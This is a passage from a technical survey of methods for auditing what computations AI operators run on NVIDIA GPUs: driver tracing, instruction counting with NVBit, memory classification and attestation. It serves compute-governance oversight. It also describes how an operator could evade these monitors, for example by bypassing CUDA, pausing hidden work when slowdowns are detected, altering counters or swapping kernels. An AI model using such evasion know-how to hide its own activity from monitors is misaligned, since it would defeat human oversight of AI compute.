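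A substitute library intercepts only calls from one library to another, and an operator can avoid those calls. Yan and colleagues wrote their own commands into the pushbuffer and GPFIFO and rang the doorbell, which made the GPU copy data without a call to CUDA's copy function. An operator could presumably launch kernels the same way, but would also have to construct the QMDs. Starting the hidden program without the substitute library would be even easier.

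### Instrumenting the open kernel modules

A program that bypasses CUDA still has to write to the doorbell register, and it can't do so until the kernel-mode driver has mapped that register into its memory. Yan and colleagues therefore changed the mapping function in NVIDIA's open kernel modules so that it also sets a hardware watchpoint, a CPU feature normally used by debuggers that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address.

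When the user-mode driver rings the doorbell, the watchpoint pauses it and hands control to the modified kernel-mode driver. Yan and colleagues couldn't tell from the doorbell register which channel had submitted work, because it always returned zero when they read it. They therefore mapped an ordinary page of memory in its place, read the channel number from that page and forwarded it to the real register. They used the channel number to find the newest GPFIFO entry and, from that, the new commands. They read the commands while the driver was still paused, so nothing could change. Reading the same memory at regular intervals would have been simpler, but could miss submissions or catch them half-written.

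In one trace by Yan and colleagues, a program copies 64 MB and the driver submits fifteen 32-bit words. The first word, 0x20048100, is a header that assigns the next four words to consecutive fields of the GPU's copy engine. Those words hold the source and destination addresses, each split across two words. A later word, 0x04000000, gives the copy's length, 67,108,864 bytes, and another starts the copy. The researchers could name these fields because NVIDIA publishes the header files that define them.

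The trace doesn't always include the data being copied. On the traced system, the driver embedded host-to-GPU copies smaller than 24 KiB in the pushbuffer, where an auditor can read them. For larger copies, the commands contain only addresses, so an auditor who wants the data, which could be a kernel's machine code, has to read it from memory before the program overwrites it.

CUDA Graphs are a bigger obstacle. They let a program define a sequence of kernels once and launch it with a single call, which saves time in repetitive work such as AI training. Yan and colleagues traced the launch of graphs with up to 2,000 kernels. Under CUDA 11.8, the longest graph needed 45,476 bytes of commands, and the number of doorbell writes grew with graph length. Under CUDA 13.0, the same graph needed 2,216 bytes and one doorbell write.

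An auditor who counted doorbell writes under CUDA 13.0 would therefore record one submission for 2,000 kernels. The commands contain about one byte per kernel, so most of each kernel's description must have reached the GPU earlier, presumably when the program uploaded the graph. The auditor would have to capture that upload and understand how the launch refers to it. Yan and colleagues did not attempt this. They could recover the names of the command fields, but many are internal NVIDIA terms with no public explanation, so they measured the volume of commands instead of interpreting each one. Neither of their case studies decodes a QMD.

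Their experiments used one GPU model, the A40 from the Ampere generation, and a patched Linux kernel. They argue that submission works the same way across generations and that another model only needs different header files. That is plausible, but they did not test it on Hopper or Blackwell. They also measured performance with the unmodified driver, so it is unclear how much tracing would slow a busy server.

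Smaller changes to the open modules can expose decisions about memory management and scheduling. *gpu_ext* (2025) does this with about 100 added lines, and lets an administrator set a task's priority and time slice or block it from using the GPU. An auditor could use the same places in the code to log which tasks received GPU time, which might reveal a hidden training process like the one in Kimpson's test.

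### What moved into the firmware

When the nouveau developers began using mmiotrace, the driver on the host did much of the GPU's set-up and management by writing to registers. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier version of Gu, Stephen and colleagues' study, explains that the GSP takes over initialisation and resource management from the kernel-mode driver. The driver now sends a request to the GSP, whose firmware does the work inside the chip and sends back a reply. A trace on the host contains the request and the reply but none of the firmware's own register accesses.

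Gu and colleagues intercepted every request from the kernel-mode driver and labelled them using the encodings of 1,588 command types extracted from NVIDIA's software development kit. Such a log would show an auditor what the driver requested, but the auditor would have to trust that the firmware carried out those requests and did nothing else.

Ordinary kernel launches still bypass the GSP, so the move into firmware hinders audits of the chip's configuration more than audits of which kernels ran.

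Firmware signatures also blocked a method that Zhu and colleagues had used to run their own code on one of an older NVIDIA GPU's auxiliary processors, where it could read and write the host's memory. They were demonstrating an attack, but an auditor might have used the same method to install a measuring program.

Much of the public description of how this firmware starts comes from Nova, a newer Linux driver. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Nova is intended to replace nouveau for GPUs that have a GSP. The documentation also describes a large change between GPU generations. On Ampere, the driver must extract code from the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card, then manage two control processors through several loading stages. According to a patch in Patchew's *nova-core*, one piece of that code, FWSEC, checks firmware after a reset and loads code onto the GSP and other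 controllers. An auditor who traced the driver could follow what it does at each stage.

On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver waits for the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) to start, sends it one message and receives a success or error response. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the message includes the address of a firmware image, its hash, a public key, a signature and the start-up parameters for the GSP. An auditor can record the hash and compare it with that of a known NVIDIA release. The signature is harder to assess from the host because the driver also supplies the public key. The check only works if the FSP can independently recognise that key as NVIDIA's, and the documentation doesn't explain how it does so.

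Software can also query the FSP about settings that NVIDIA calls "knobs", including the confidential computing mode. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value for later ones. Nova reads only the knob for sharing a GPU among virtual machines, but an auditor could use the same interface to check other settings.

Fernandes (2025), who submitted a related page in *docs* from an NVIDIA address, wrote that all its information came from public sources, such as NVIDIA's open modules and nouveau's code. Nova's documentation therefore doesn't amount to a new disclosure by NVIDIA. It also differs in places from what Gu and colleagues found. It expands FMC, the name of the image that the FSP checks, as "Falcon Microcontroller", whereas Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". The documentation also describes no role for SEC2, another security processor, in starting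 Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Gu and colleagues read NVIDIA's driver as allowing SEC2 to start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. Both accounts could be right if Blackwell supports two ways of starting, but neither source establishes whether it does.

### What confidential computing mode hides

NVIDIA's GPUs have had a confidential computing mode since the Hopper generation. The customer works in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the GPU extends this protection to its own memory. NVIDIA published only an outline of how the mode works. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed more of it on an H100 and presented their work at the MLSys 2026 conference.

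The researchers worked in three stages. In "Blueprint" they identified the processors involved and their roles, in "Bootstrap" they followed the GPU's start-up until it reached a trusted state, and in "Bridge" they tested whether data stay protected between the CPU and the GPU. They instrumented the open drivers, replaced OpenSSL with their own version, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

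In their reconstruction, the FSP starts the GSP, which agrees on a secret with the kernel-mode driver. The two sides derive 44 encryption and signing keys from this secret. SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming data and erases memory after use. Gu and colleagues think that SEC2 also switches the mode on and produces the GPU's attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents describe it that way, but an NVIDIA talk attributed both jobs to the FSP. They couldn't resolve the conflict because the firmware is closed. They argue that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

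In confidential computing mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the registers. To measure its effect, Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of BAR0 four bytes at a time, once with the mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% (the remainder) | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues summarise this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers. The paper's wording is more careful, because 99.78% is the share of reads that returned zero, and a zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with nothing behind it. Most addresses had also returned errors before the mode was on. The drop in non-zero values, from about 333,000 to 1,042, is more informative and shows that the firewall hides nearly everything the host could read before. Gu and colleagues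 couldn't find out what the 1,042 remaining fields do and ask NVIDIA to explain them.

The firewall also keeps the host out of the protected region of GPU memory, which can cover about 90% of the total. Data travelling to or from that region pass through a shared buffer that the host can read, so the sender has to encrypt or sign them first. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of traffic that cross this way. CUDA traffic matters most to an auditor because it includes kernels, arguments and QMDs, but it is also the only kind for which they marked both confidentiality and integrity as unknown. They saw the user-mode driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. However, the driver prepares launches in closed code, and they label their account of how it protects those launches as speculation.

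Some information about the other traffic still leaks. The driver encrypts the content of its requests to the GSP but leaves their headers readable, including sequence numbers and the number of queue elements each request occupies. When a request occupies several elements, an observer can identify its type from this number with high accuracy. Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less.

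An auditor on the host could use these leaks to tell that the GPU was being managed, but they reveal little about which kernels ran. They are also a poor basis for an audit because Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA as security problems and recommended fixes.

Confidentiality and auditing are hard to reconcile here because the mode is designed to protect against the host's administrator, and an auditor on the host has the same access as that administrator. An operator that controls both the host and the virtual machine could protect its customers and block the auditor by switching the mode on. If the auditor insisted on switching it off, the customers' data would be exposed to the host.

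### Moving the auditor inside

Confidential computing mode doesn't rule out this kind of tracing, because the auditor's tools can run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the customer's software handles data before encryption. Gu and colleagues assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine and ran their instrumented drivers and substitute OpenSSL inside it.

An auditor who observes the user-mode driver's calls to OpenSSL should be able to read more than Gu and colleagues reported, because the driver has to pass in the unencrypted data, which may include kernel code and QMDs. Gu and colleagues identified the keys but did not reconstruct launches from the data. Yan and colleagues' method would probably need changes to work in this mode, because it reads the GPFIFO and pushbuffer directly, and these are likely to be encrypted or in protected GPU memory.

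The arrangement also requires control over the virtual machine. Customers normally administer their own machines, so they could remove the auditor's tools or feed them false data. The two sides would have to agree on a system image that contains the instrumented driver, and the customer would give up the right to change the operating system or load another driver. The auditor would then need evidence that the agreed image and genuine GPU firmware are running. Signed attestation reports might provide this evidence, within limits that a later section describes.

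The customer would need assurances too, because a program that can read every launch can probably also read model weights and users' data. One solution is to let the customer inspect the auditor's code and to restrict what that code may send out, for example to launch counts and kernel hashes.

Both sides would depend on the CPU's protection of the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published attacks on AMD's and Intel's versions of this protection, and warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. An operator with physical control of the host is in a good position to attempt such an attack.

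Scale is a further problem for large training runs. Gu and colleagues could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. Newer software supports several, but on Hopper it leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. An auditor inside one virtual machine also sees only that machine's GPUs, so they would need another way to account for the operator's other chips.

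## Reading and counting what a program does

A trace of the driver can give an auditor a kernel's machine code, its arguments and the number of thread blocks. The auditor must then work out what the code computes, by reading it or by inserting counters and running it. Most audits would need both methods, because the code alone rarely determines how often a loop repeats, and an instruction count means little to someone who doesn't know what the instructions do.

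### Lifting SASS into a compiler's language

Few analysis tools support SASS, so researchers translate it into LLVM IR, the language the LLVM compiler framework uses between source code and machine code. Many existing tools can analyse LLVM IR, for example to trace where a value came from. Researchers call this "lifting" because LLVM IR is closer to source code than SASS is.

*NVLift*, by Wan, Tan and Tian, lifts SASS for NVIDIA's Turing generation. Their program disassembles a CUBIN, splits each line into an operation and its operands, and builds a control-flow graph, a map of which stretches of code can follow which. It then works out whether each value is an integer, a floating-point number or an address, and replaces each instruction with equivalent LLVM code.

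One example is `IMAD R3, R3, c[0x0][0x4], R4`, which multiplies R3 by a constant, adds R4 and stores the result in R3. The constant is the height of a thread block. R3 and R4 hold the block's vertical index and the thread's vertical index within the block, so the instruction computes the thread's vertical position in the whole launch. An auditor can learn this only by tracing the values back to where the kernel loaded them.

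To find out what each instruction does, Wan and colleagues combined NVIDIA's PTX documentation with earlier reverse engineering and a manual for Nintendo Switch developers that covers the older Maxwell instructions. They checked their conclusions with cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's debugger. They stopped a program just before an instruction, put chosen values into its registers, executed a single step and compared the result with their prediction.

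NVLift supports 47 of Turing's 163 operations. These 47 account for 88.39% of the 90 million instructions that Wan and colleagues found in 18 NVIDIA libraries. But none of the 47 uses the tensor cores, so NVLift could not lift a tensor-core kernel for the matrix product in the first section. An operation's share of the instructions in a file can differ greatly from its share of the arithmetic, because an ordinary multiply-add performs 64 FLOP across the 32 threads of a warp, while a single tensor-core instruction can perform thousands.

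Wan and colleagues wrote 11 kernels for common neural network operations and lifted all of them with NVLift. They then compiled the lifted code, ran it on a GPU and compared its output with that of code compiled directly from the source. Five kernels passed. The other six tried to access invalid memory addresses, probably because NVLift had misinterpreted how the original code calculates them.

In *CuLifter*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) got much further, lifting all 11,977 Hopper kernels in their collection in under five hours on one CPU core. Most of the kernels came from the closed libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN. To test the lifted code, they ran it on a CPU and compared its output with a reference. They could test only 3,584 kernels, because the others had no identifiable output or crashed on the invented inputs. Of the kernels tested, 3,452 (96.3%) passed.

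A kernel can be lifted successfully and still be translated incorrectly. When Zhao and colleagues turned off type recovery, their tool still produced valid LLVM code for 204 of 229 test programs, but only 30 ran correctly. Types are hard to recover because NVIDIA's compiler often treats a floating-point number's bits as an integer to save time. Zhao and colleagues found more than 1.5 million places where the type changes without a conversion, whereas Wan and colleagues had assumed that the compiler doesn't do this.

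Zhao and colleagues' pass rate is also weaker evidence for matrix kernels than for others. The CPU has no tensor cores, so they replaced tensor-core instructions with loops of ordinary multiplications. They describe these loops as correct for "lane 0", the first of a warp's 32 threads.

### The matrix product as a number of instructions

As its modifier suggests, HMMA.16816 multiplies a 16 by 16 matrix by a 16 by 8 matrix. Each of the 128 results takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, so the instruction performs 2 × 16 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues report that each of the warp's 32 threads receives four 32-bit results in its registers, or 128 in total, which supports this reading of the modifier.

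Multiplying the two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 137,438,953,472 FLOP. Dividing that total by the FLOP per instruction gives the number of instructions an auditor should expect.

| Shape of the instruction | FLOP per instruction | Instructions expected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 8 × 16 | 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| 64 × 128 × 16 (Hopper) | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| 64 × 256 × 16 (Hopper) | 524,288 | 262,144 |

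The kernel's listing contains far fewer HMMA instructions. Suppose each thread block computes a tile of 128 by 128 results with eight warps, and a loop works through the shared dimension of the two matrices 64 entries at a time. Each iteration then needs 512 HMMA instructions, or 64 per warp, and the loop repeats 4,096 / 64 = 64 times. The total is 64 instructions × 64 iterations × 8 warps × 1,024 blocks = 33,554,432, as expected. An auditor who counted only the 64 HMMA lines in the loop and multiplied by 4,096 FLOP per instruction would report 262,144 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than 500,000.

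Static reading therefore gives a formula rather than a total. The number of blocks and the matrix dimension, which sets the number of iterations, have to come from the driver trace.

The code may also not show which warps do the arithmetic. *Warpline* (Yin, Grover and Zhou, 2026) examines a matrix kernel for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a Blackwell GPU. Each block has 12 warps, and some of them reach a jump whose destination depends on a value in shared memory, the SM's fast memory. Yin and colleagues had to run the kernel to see where each warp went. Two warps loaded data, eight handled the results, one had no work loop, and only one issued the matrix instructions. Multiplying that warp's count of matrix instructions by 12 would inflate the total twelvefold. NVLift doesn't support such indirect jumps, and PNF Software's experimental decompiler doesn't read the tables of jump destinations,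 so neither could have shown which warps did the arithmetic.

Some kernels also assign work to blocks while they run. *Xtrace* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of FlashAttention-4, an open-source kernel for the attention step of language models, in which the hardware assigns a block a new tile when it finishes the last one. An auditor can't tell from the code how many tiles a given block will process, but can still predict the total work for the launch if the number of tiles and the work in each are known.

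Before any of this, the auditor has to find the right code, which for `y = x @ w` is in cuBLAS. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a tool that counts tensor-core instructions in a compiled program. If it finds none, it checks whether the program calls cuBLAS, because the count is also zero for a program that leaves all its matrix arithmetic to a library. Reading the library doesn't show which of its many kernels the program used. Zhao and colleagues lifted 4,137 kernels from cuBLAS alone, and only a record of launches shows which of them ran.

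### Inserting counters

A counter inside the kernel avoids most of these calculations. *NVBit* (2019) introduced NVIDIA's tool of the same name, which inserts code into compiled kernels while a program runs. The tool therefore needs no source code and also works on kernels in precompiled libraries.

*NVBit*, a university lecture by Chaudhuri, explains how to use the tool. An auditor would write a counting function and compile it into a library that loads with the application. NVBit calls the library at the beginning and end of every call to the CUDA driver. When the application first launches a kernel, the library can list the kernel's instructions and insert a call to the counting function before each HMMA instruction. NVBit then compiles the modified kernel. At each later launch, the library chooses whether to run the original or the modified version.

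The auditor has to decide what counts as one execution. The counting function runs in every thread of a warp. If each thread added one, the count for the matrix product would be 1,073,741,824 instead of 33,554,432, so one thread should count for the whole warp.

On Hopper, even this method may overcount by a factor of four. For the 64 × 128 × 16 instruction, Zhao and colleagues list 64 result registers per thread. The instruction produces 8,192 results, which would fill those registers in 128 threads, or four warps. If all four warps execute the instruction together and the tool counts each of them, the count for the 64 × 256 × 16 version of the product will be 1,048,576 rather than 262,144. An auditor can find the right factor by running a product of known size on their own GPU.

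Counting slows the program down. NVBit has to save the kernel's registers before each inserted call and restore them afterwards. Chaudhuri also mentions the time to compile the modified kernel, but attributes most of the overhead to the inserted function, because it runs every time the program reaches the instruction.

Counting whole basic blocks adds less overhead. A basic block is a run of instructions that the program always enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. If the loop in the example is one basic block, a single call per iteration can add 64 to the total, so each warp makes 64 calls instead of 4,096. The auditor could also count only some launches, since a simple matrix kernel always executes the same number of HMMA instructions for the same dimensions.

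Huang and colleagues consider NVBit's calls too slow for tracing performance. Their tool, Xtrace, instead inserts a few instructions directly into the kernel. It looks for registers whose values the kernel no longer needs, uses them for the measurement and sets the scheduling bits so that neither the kernel nor the inserted code reads a value too early. On three GPU models, two from NVIDIA and one from AMD, it slowed kernels by 0.9–2.8% and left 94–98% of the original instructions unchanged. Most of the changed instructions were branches, whose destinations had moved.

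Huang and colleagues compared this with tools that add measuring code before compilation. In FlashAttention-3, the added code kept the compiler from overlapping several steps, so the tools measured a noticeably different program. Across three kernels, the tools preserved only 8–48% of the instructions. An auditor usually couldn't use them because they need the source or PTX code, which closed libraries often don't include.

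Yin and colleagues' tool, Warpline, also works on compiled kernels. It added a median of 1.2% to the running time of 35 kernels on a Blackwell B200, and it traced three closed-source kernels from cuBLAS and cuDNN. Both tools are meant to help programmers make kernels faster, so they record when events happen rather than how many FLOP a kernel performs. But a counter needs less data than a timeline, and Warpline already records execution counts in a preliminary run. It therefore seems feasible to count matrix instructions while adding a few per cent to the running time, though neither team tested this.

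Any inserted code changes the kernel's bytes, so an auditor who also wants to compare the kernel with a declared version has to do so before inserting the counters.

### When the count and the arithmetic differ

Even an exact instruction count can give the wrong FLOP, because the same instruction doesn't always do the same amount of arithmetic.

Almost any SASS instruction can have a predicate. For example, `@P0 FFMA` performs a multiply-add only in threads where P0 is true. If P0 is true in 10 of a warp's 32 threads, the instruction performs 20 FLOP, but a tool that assumes a full warp reports 64. NVBit can pass the predicate's value to the counting function, which can then ignore threads where it is false. A tool that adds a fixed number for each basic block would miss the difference, because a predicate can switch off an instruction in the middle of a block.

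The compiler also uses arithmetic instructions for purposes other than arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues found an HFMA2, which multiplies and adds pairs of 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose operands were zeros and the constant 2.384185791015625e-07. In 16-bit format, that constant has the same bits as the integer 4, and the instruction puts a 4 into a register for an address calculation. Counting it as arithmetic would add four FLOP per thread. Similarly, IMAD.MOV uses the integer multiplier to copy a value. Such errors hardly matter in a matrix kernel, where the tensor cores do most of the arithmetic, but they could distort the count for a kernel that does little arithmetic.

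The number format changes the size of the matrices. In PTX, Hopper's matrix instructions for 8-bit numbers cover 32 entries of the shared dimension, compared with 16 for 16-bit numbers. A 64 × 256 × 32 instruction performs 1,048,576 FLOP, and the example would need 131,072 of them. An auditor who assumed the 16-bit shape would report half the true amount. The auditor also has to search for every family of matrix instructions. The tool in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* looks for five, including IMMA, which multiplies integers. Integer operations are not strictly FLOP, but an operator can run a neural network with them, and an auditor who counted only floating-point instructions would miss them.

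Sparsity causes a similar ambiguity. Tensor cores since the Ampere generation have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The program stores only the other two values and their positions, and the hardware skips the multiplications by the omitted zeros. The sparse 16-bit instruction on Hopper has a nominal shape of 64 × 256 × 32, or 1,048,576 FLOP, but the tensor cores perform only half of them. An auditor should say which figure they report. Zeros in an ordinary matrix don't reduce the FLOP count, because dense instructions multiply them like any other number.

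Kernels may also do more arithmetic than the mathematics requires. If the matrices had 4,100 rows and columns, the kernel in the example would need 33 tiles in each direction instead of 32, and 65 iterations instead of 64. It would pad the matrices with zeros and execute 36,241,920 HMMA instructions, or about 148 billion FLOP, while the product needs only 138 billion. Counting instructions measures the arithmetic the chip does, which here would be 7.7% more than an estimate from the matrix sizes.

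### Finding weights and caches in memory

An operation count doesn't show what the work was for, but knowing what the data in memory represent would help. In a 2025 research note, researchers used NVBit to identify which parts of a GPU's memory hold a model's weights, its outputs and its KV-cache, the intermediate results a language model keeps to avoid reprocessing earlier text.

Their work is part of a proposal for "virtual embassies", monitoring programs that would run inside an AI company's inference systems and answer agreed questions for outside parties. These questions include how much autonomous research an organisation has used internally and how much autonomous hacking it has sold to customers in a particular country. The monitor would first have to find the relevant data in memory, whatever model or software the company used and even if the company tried to interfere. The researchers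 had already shown that this was possible for inference on a CPU when no one interfered, and wanted to repeat it on a GPU.

The researchers used NVBit to insert code that reads the addresses in each memory instruction. They could not use NVIDIA's ordinary performance counters, which software reads through an interface called CUPTI, because those counters can count how many times an SM loaded data from memory but cannot record which addresses it loaded from.

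A busy GPU produces far too many memory accesses to store individually or send to the host, so the inserted code had to keep a running summary on the GPU itself. The researchers divided memory into 4 KB pages and recorded features of the accesses to each page, such as whether they were reads or writes, their data type and how they used the cache. Exact counts of 60 features for every page of an 80 GB GPU would have taken about 10 GB of memory that the model may need.

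They made the summary several orders of magnitude smaller with count-min sketches, a standard method for approximate counting. A sketch has several rows of counters, with far fewer counters than there are pages. When the program accesses a page, the inserted code selects one counter in each row, using a different hash function for each, and adds one to it. The estimated total for a page is the smallest value among its counters. Pages can share counters, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. The researchers recorded memory allocations and releases by the host exactly, because these are rare.

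The researchers then generated about 1,000 inference runs with different model architectures and sizes, batch sizes, text lengths and methods of choosing the next word. Since they knew what each page contained, they could train a small neural network to predict the contents from the recorded features. The network classified 95% of pages correctly on runs it had not seen. Random guessing would have been right for about 7%, and always choosing the most common type of data for about 33%.

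This is a strong result for a feasibility study, and it shows that the summaries retain most of the useful information. But accuracy per page gives more weight to large objects. On a full 80 GB GPU, 5% of the pages is 4 GB, enough to hold every page of a small but important object, such as the model's output scores. The results also cover only inference runs that the researchers generated themselves, so they don't show how well the method works on a company's own software.

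Most importantly for an audit, the researchers didn't test the method against an operator who interferes, and they list this as future work. An operator could, for example, add meaningless reads and writes to make a cache look like weights, or move data around during a run. The researchers suggest reducing the overhead by instrumenting only every Nth kernel, but this would give an operator more room to hide such changes. They also suggest analysing the kernels' machine code instead of training a neural network. This might be harder to fool, since a kernel has to use the real weights to produce the right output.

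If the method can be made reliable, it would help an auditor interpret an operation count. Suppose the auditor knew that `w` is a weight matrix and that `x` has one row for each token, a short piece of text that a language model processes as a unit. The 137 billion FLOP would then be the work of applying 16.8 million weights to 4,096 tokens, at two FLOP per weight and token. The auditor could also use the size of the KV-cache to roughly check how much text is in use.

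Writes to the weights would be even more informative. Inference normally leaves the weights unchanged once they are loaded, so repeated writes to memory pages that hold weights would be good evidence of training. The auditor could also hash the weights to check whether the operator was running the declared model.

None of this would directly answer the questions about research or hacking. The monitor would also have to work out what the model was doing with its computations, which the researchers treat as a separate problem.

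### Kernels outside the tool's view

NVBit works inside one process and relies on calls to the CUDA driver. It doesn't detect kernels in another process that runs without it, or on another GPU. It would probably also miss a program that writes commands straight into the GPU's queues, as Yan and colleagues did for copies. If an operator could replace a kernel's code after NVBit had inspected it, as Zhu and colleagues did on older GPUs, the counters might disappear with the original code.

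An operator who controls the host could also change the results, because the counters are ordinary data in memory. Even without changing them, a program could detect from the GPU's clock that its kernels had slowed, then pause any undeclared work until the measurement ended. Tools with an overhead of 1% or 2% would be harder to detect this way than NVBit.

An auditor could look for missing launches by comparing the tool's list with a record of doorbell writes from a modified kernel-mode driver. A write with no corresponding launch on the list would be suspicious. The comparison is less useful when the operator uses CUDA Graphs, because one write can then start thousands of kernels.

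Dependence on NVIDIA is a practical problem as well as a question of trust. NVIDIA calls NVBit a research prototype and doesn't guarantee support. One version of NVBit's instructions requires a driver no newer than the 555 series and lists no Blackwell GPUs. eunomia-dev's *NVBit Tutorial* describes a version of NVBit that supports Blackwell. An auditor may therefore have to wait for NVIDIA to add support for a new chip before inspecting it, or ask the operator to install an older driver.

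The auditor also relies on NVBit to list the instructions in a kernel, so a mistake or deliberate omission in that list could make the count wrong. Xtrace provides a partial check because it has its own disassembler and doesn't use NVBit. If both tools counted 33,554,432 matrix instructions for the same launch, an error in NVBit's disassembly would be unlikely. Both tools still depend on NVIDIA's driver and firmware to load the modified kernel and execute it as written.

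## Checking that the declared program is the one running

An auditor who knows a declared kernel's machine code and exact operation count may still not know whether the chip ran it. The operator could show the auditor one kernel and launch another, swap the code after the inspection, or run an undeclared kernel beside the declared one. The tracing and counting tools can't rule these out, because their output passes through a host that the operator usually controls.

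Evidence from the chip would be harder to fake. The chip can sign a report about its condition with a key that the operator can't read. Or the auditor can give the chip a calculation that it can finish in time only if it runs the expected code and nothing else.

### What a signed report covers

NVIDIA presents attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Gu and colleagues followed the process on an H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses, which store data permanently. The GPU combines this secret key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

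Each report contains 64 records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions. The auditor's software, called the verifier, downloads NVIDIA's lists of permitted hashes for those versions and compares them with the report.

The verifier must also confirm that the signing key belongs to a real GPU. A chain of five certificates links the key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies three of the five, including the root, and the verifier replaces that root with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then queries an NVIDIA server to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

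The result is a list of claims, 31 for each GPU in the current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. They include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the hashes match. One claim confirms that the report contains a random number chosen for this request, which stops an operator from reusing an old report. Most of the others concern the certificates and reference files. No claim covers kernels, processes, the contents of memory or the number of operations, so the result should look the same whether the GPU is training a model, answering users' requests or idle.

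A check can also fail when nobody has tampered with the GPU. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently turns off faulty memory channels, which changes the hashes. With drivers older than version 550.127.05, these GPUs can fail attestation.

### From the firmware to the workload

The security company CENSUS tested attestation on H100s in Google's cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) explains that the GPU's report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the exchange of encryption keys while the GPU kept producing valid reports.

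Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU instead. On the machines CENSUS used, the Intel processor signs a report containing hashes of the confidential virtual machine's initial firmware and of software loaded during startup. CENSUS built its own system image, calculated some of these hashes in advance and found that they matched the report. An auditor could do the same with the agreed system image from the section on tracing, and include in it a launcher that accepts only declared kernels. The image's hashes would then provide some evidence about the workload, which the GPU's report alone does not.

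The auditor also needs to know that both reports come from the same machine. CENSUS had a server inside the virtual machine create a certificate and put its hash in the CPU's report. The client then used that certificate to open an encrypted connection, requested the GPU's report over it and uploaded the workload through the same server. Intel offers a service that combines the two reports, but the service forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA for verification.

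This arrangement has gaps. CENSUS found no way to rebuild the Intel module that isolates the virtual machine, so an auditor has to accept its hash as given. Google provides a tool for checking the hash of the virtual machine's firmware but does not provide the firmware's source code. The hashes also describe software only at the moment it loads. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, point out that GPU attestation offers no guarantees about what happens at runtime. Their prototype checks whether a program follows permitted paths through its CPU and GPU code, but they tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, rather than on a data-centre GPU.

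Trusting the GPU's report requires trusting NVIDIA, which installs the identity key, issues the certificates and decides which ones to revoke. NVIDIA also supplies the permitted hashes, which the verification software fetches automatically from NVIDIA's server, according to the company's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. Intel has similar power over the CPU's report. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies these reports and could therefore re-sign an altered one, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

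That may be enough for an auditor who distrusts only the operator, but it would not satisfy one who suspects that a vendor or its government might help the operator cheat.

### Timing a checksum that fills the chip

NVIDIA has continued its confidential computing mode on Blackwell and Rubin, according to Red Hat (2026), but the older A100 lacks it. Ivanov and colleagues built SAGE for the A100, and it uses no secret inside the GPU. The verifier runs on the host in an SGX enclave, an area of memory that an Intel CPU protects from the host's other software. An outside party can check the enclave through Intel's attestation.

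The verifier first fills 524,288 bytes of the GPU's memory with the code of a checksum function, followed by pseudorandom data. The verifier then sends a random challenge and starts a clock. The operator can't calculate the answer in advance because nobody can predict the challenge.

Each thread on the GPU fills its registers with values derived from the challenge and enters a loop. On every pass, the thread uses its current checksum C to choose a position in the copied data, reads the word there and adds it to C. The data include the function's own code, so the function checks itself as it runs. If an operator had altered the code, the checksum would change. To hide this, the operator would need extra instructions to test every read and substitute the original word where necessary.

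Ivanov and colleagues designed SAGE to leave no room for such instructions. A read from memory takes 250 to 500 clock cycles, and the threads spend that time on shifts, multiplications and additions that also affect the checksum. SAGE runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 SMs and gives each thread 32 registers, which uses all 65,536 registers of every SM. An intruder's program would therefore have to keep some values in shared memory, where access takes about 30 cycles instead of four.

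The GPU adds up the checksums of all its threads and returns the total. The verifier accepts the total if it is correct and arrives before a deadline.

A correct checksum shows that the function ran, but the operator could still interfere with later messages. SAGE therefore uses the checksum to set up a shared key. The verifier picks a secret number a and calculates gᵃ mod p, its public half of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a key over a public channel. It hashes this value twice and sends the result as the challenge. After the GPU calculates the checksum c, it picks a random number r and computes a chain of hashes, w₀ = H(c‖r), w₁ = H(w₀) and w₂ = H(w₁). It returns w₂ with an authentication code that only someone who knows c can produce.

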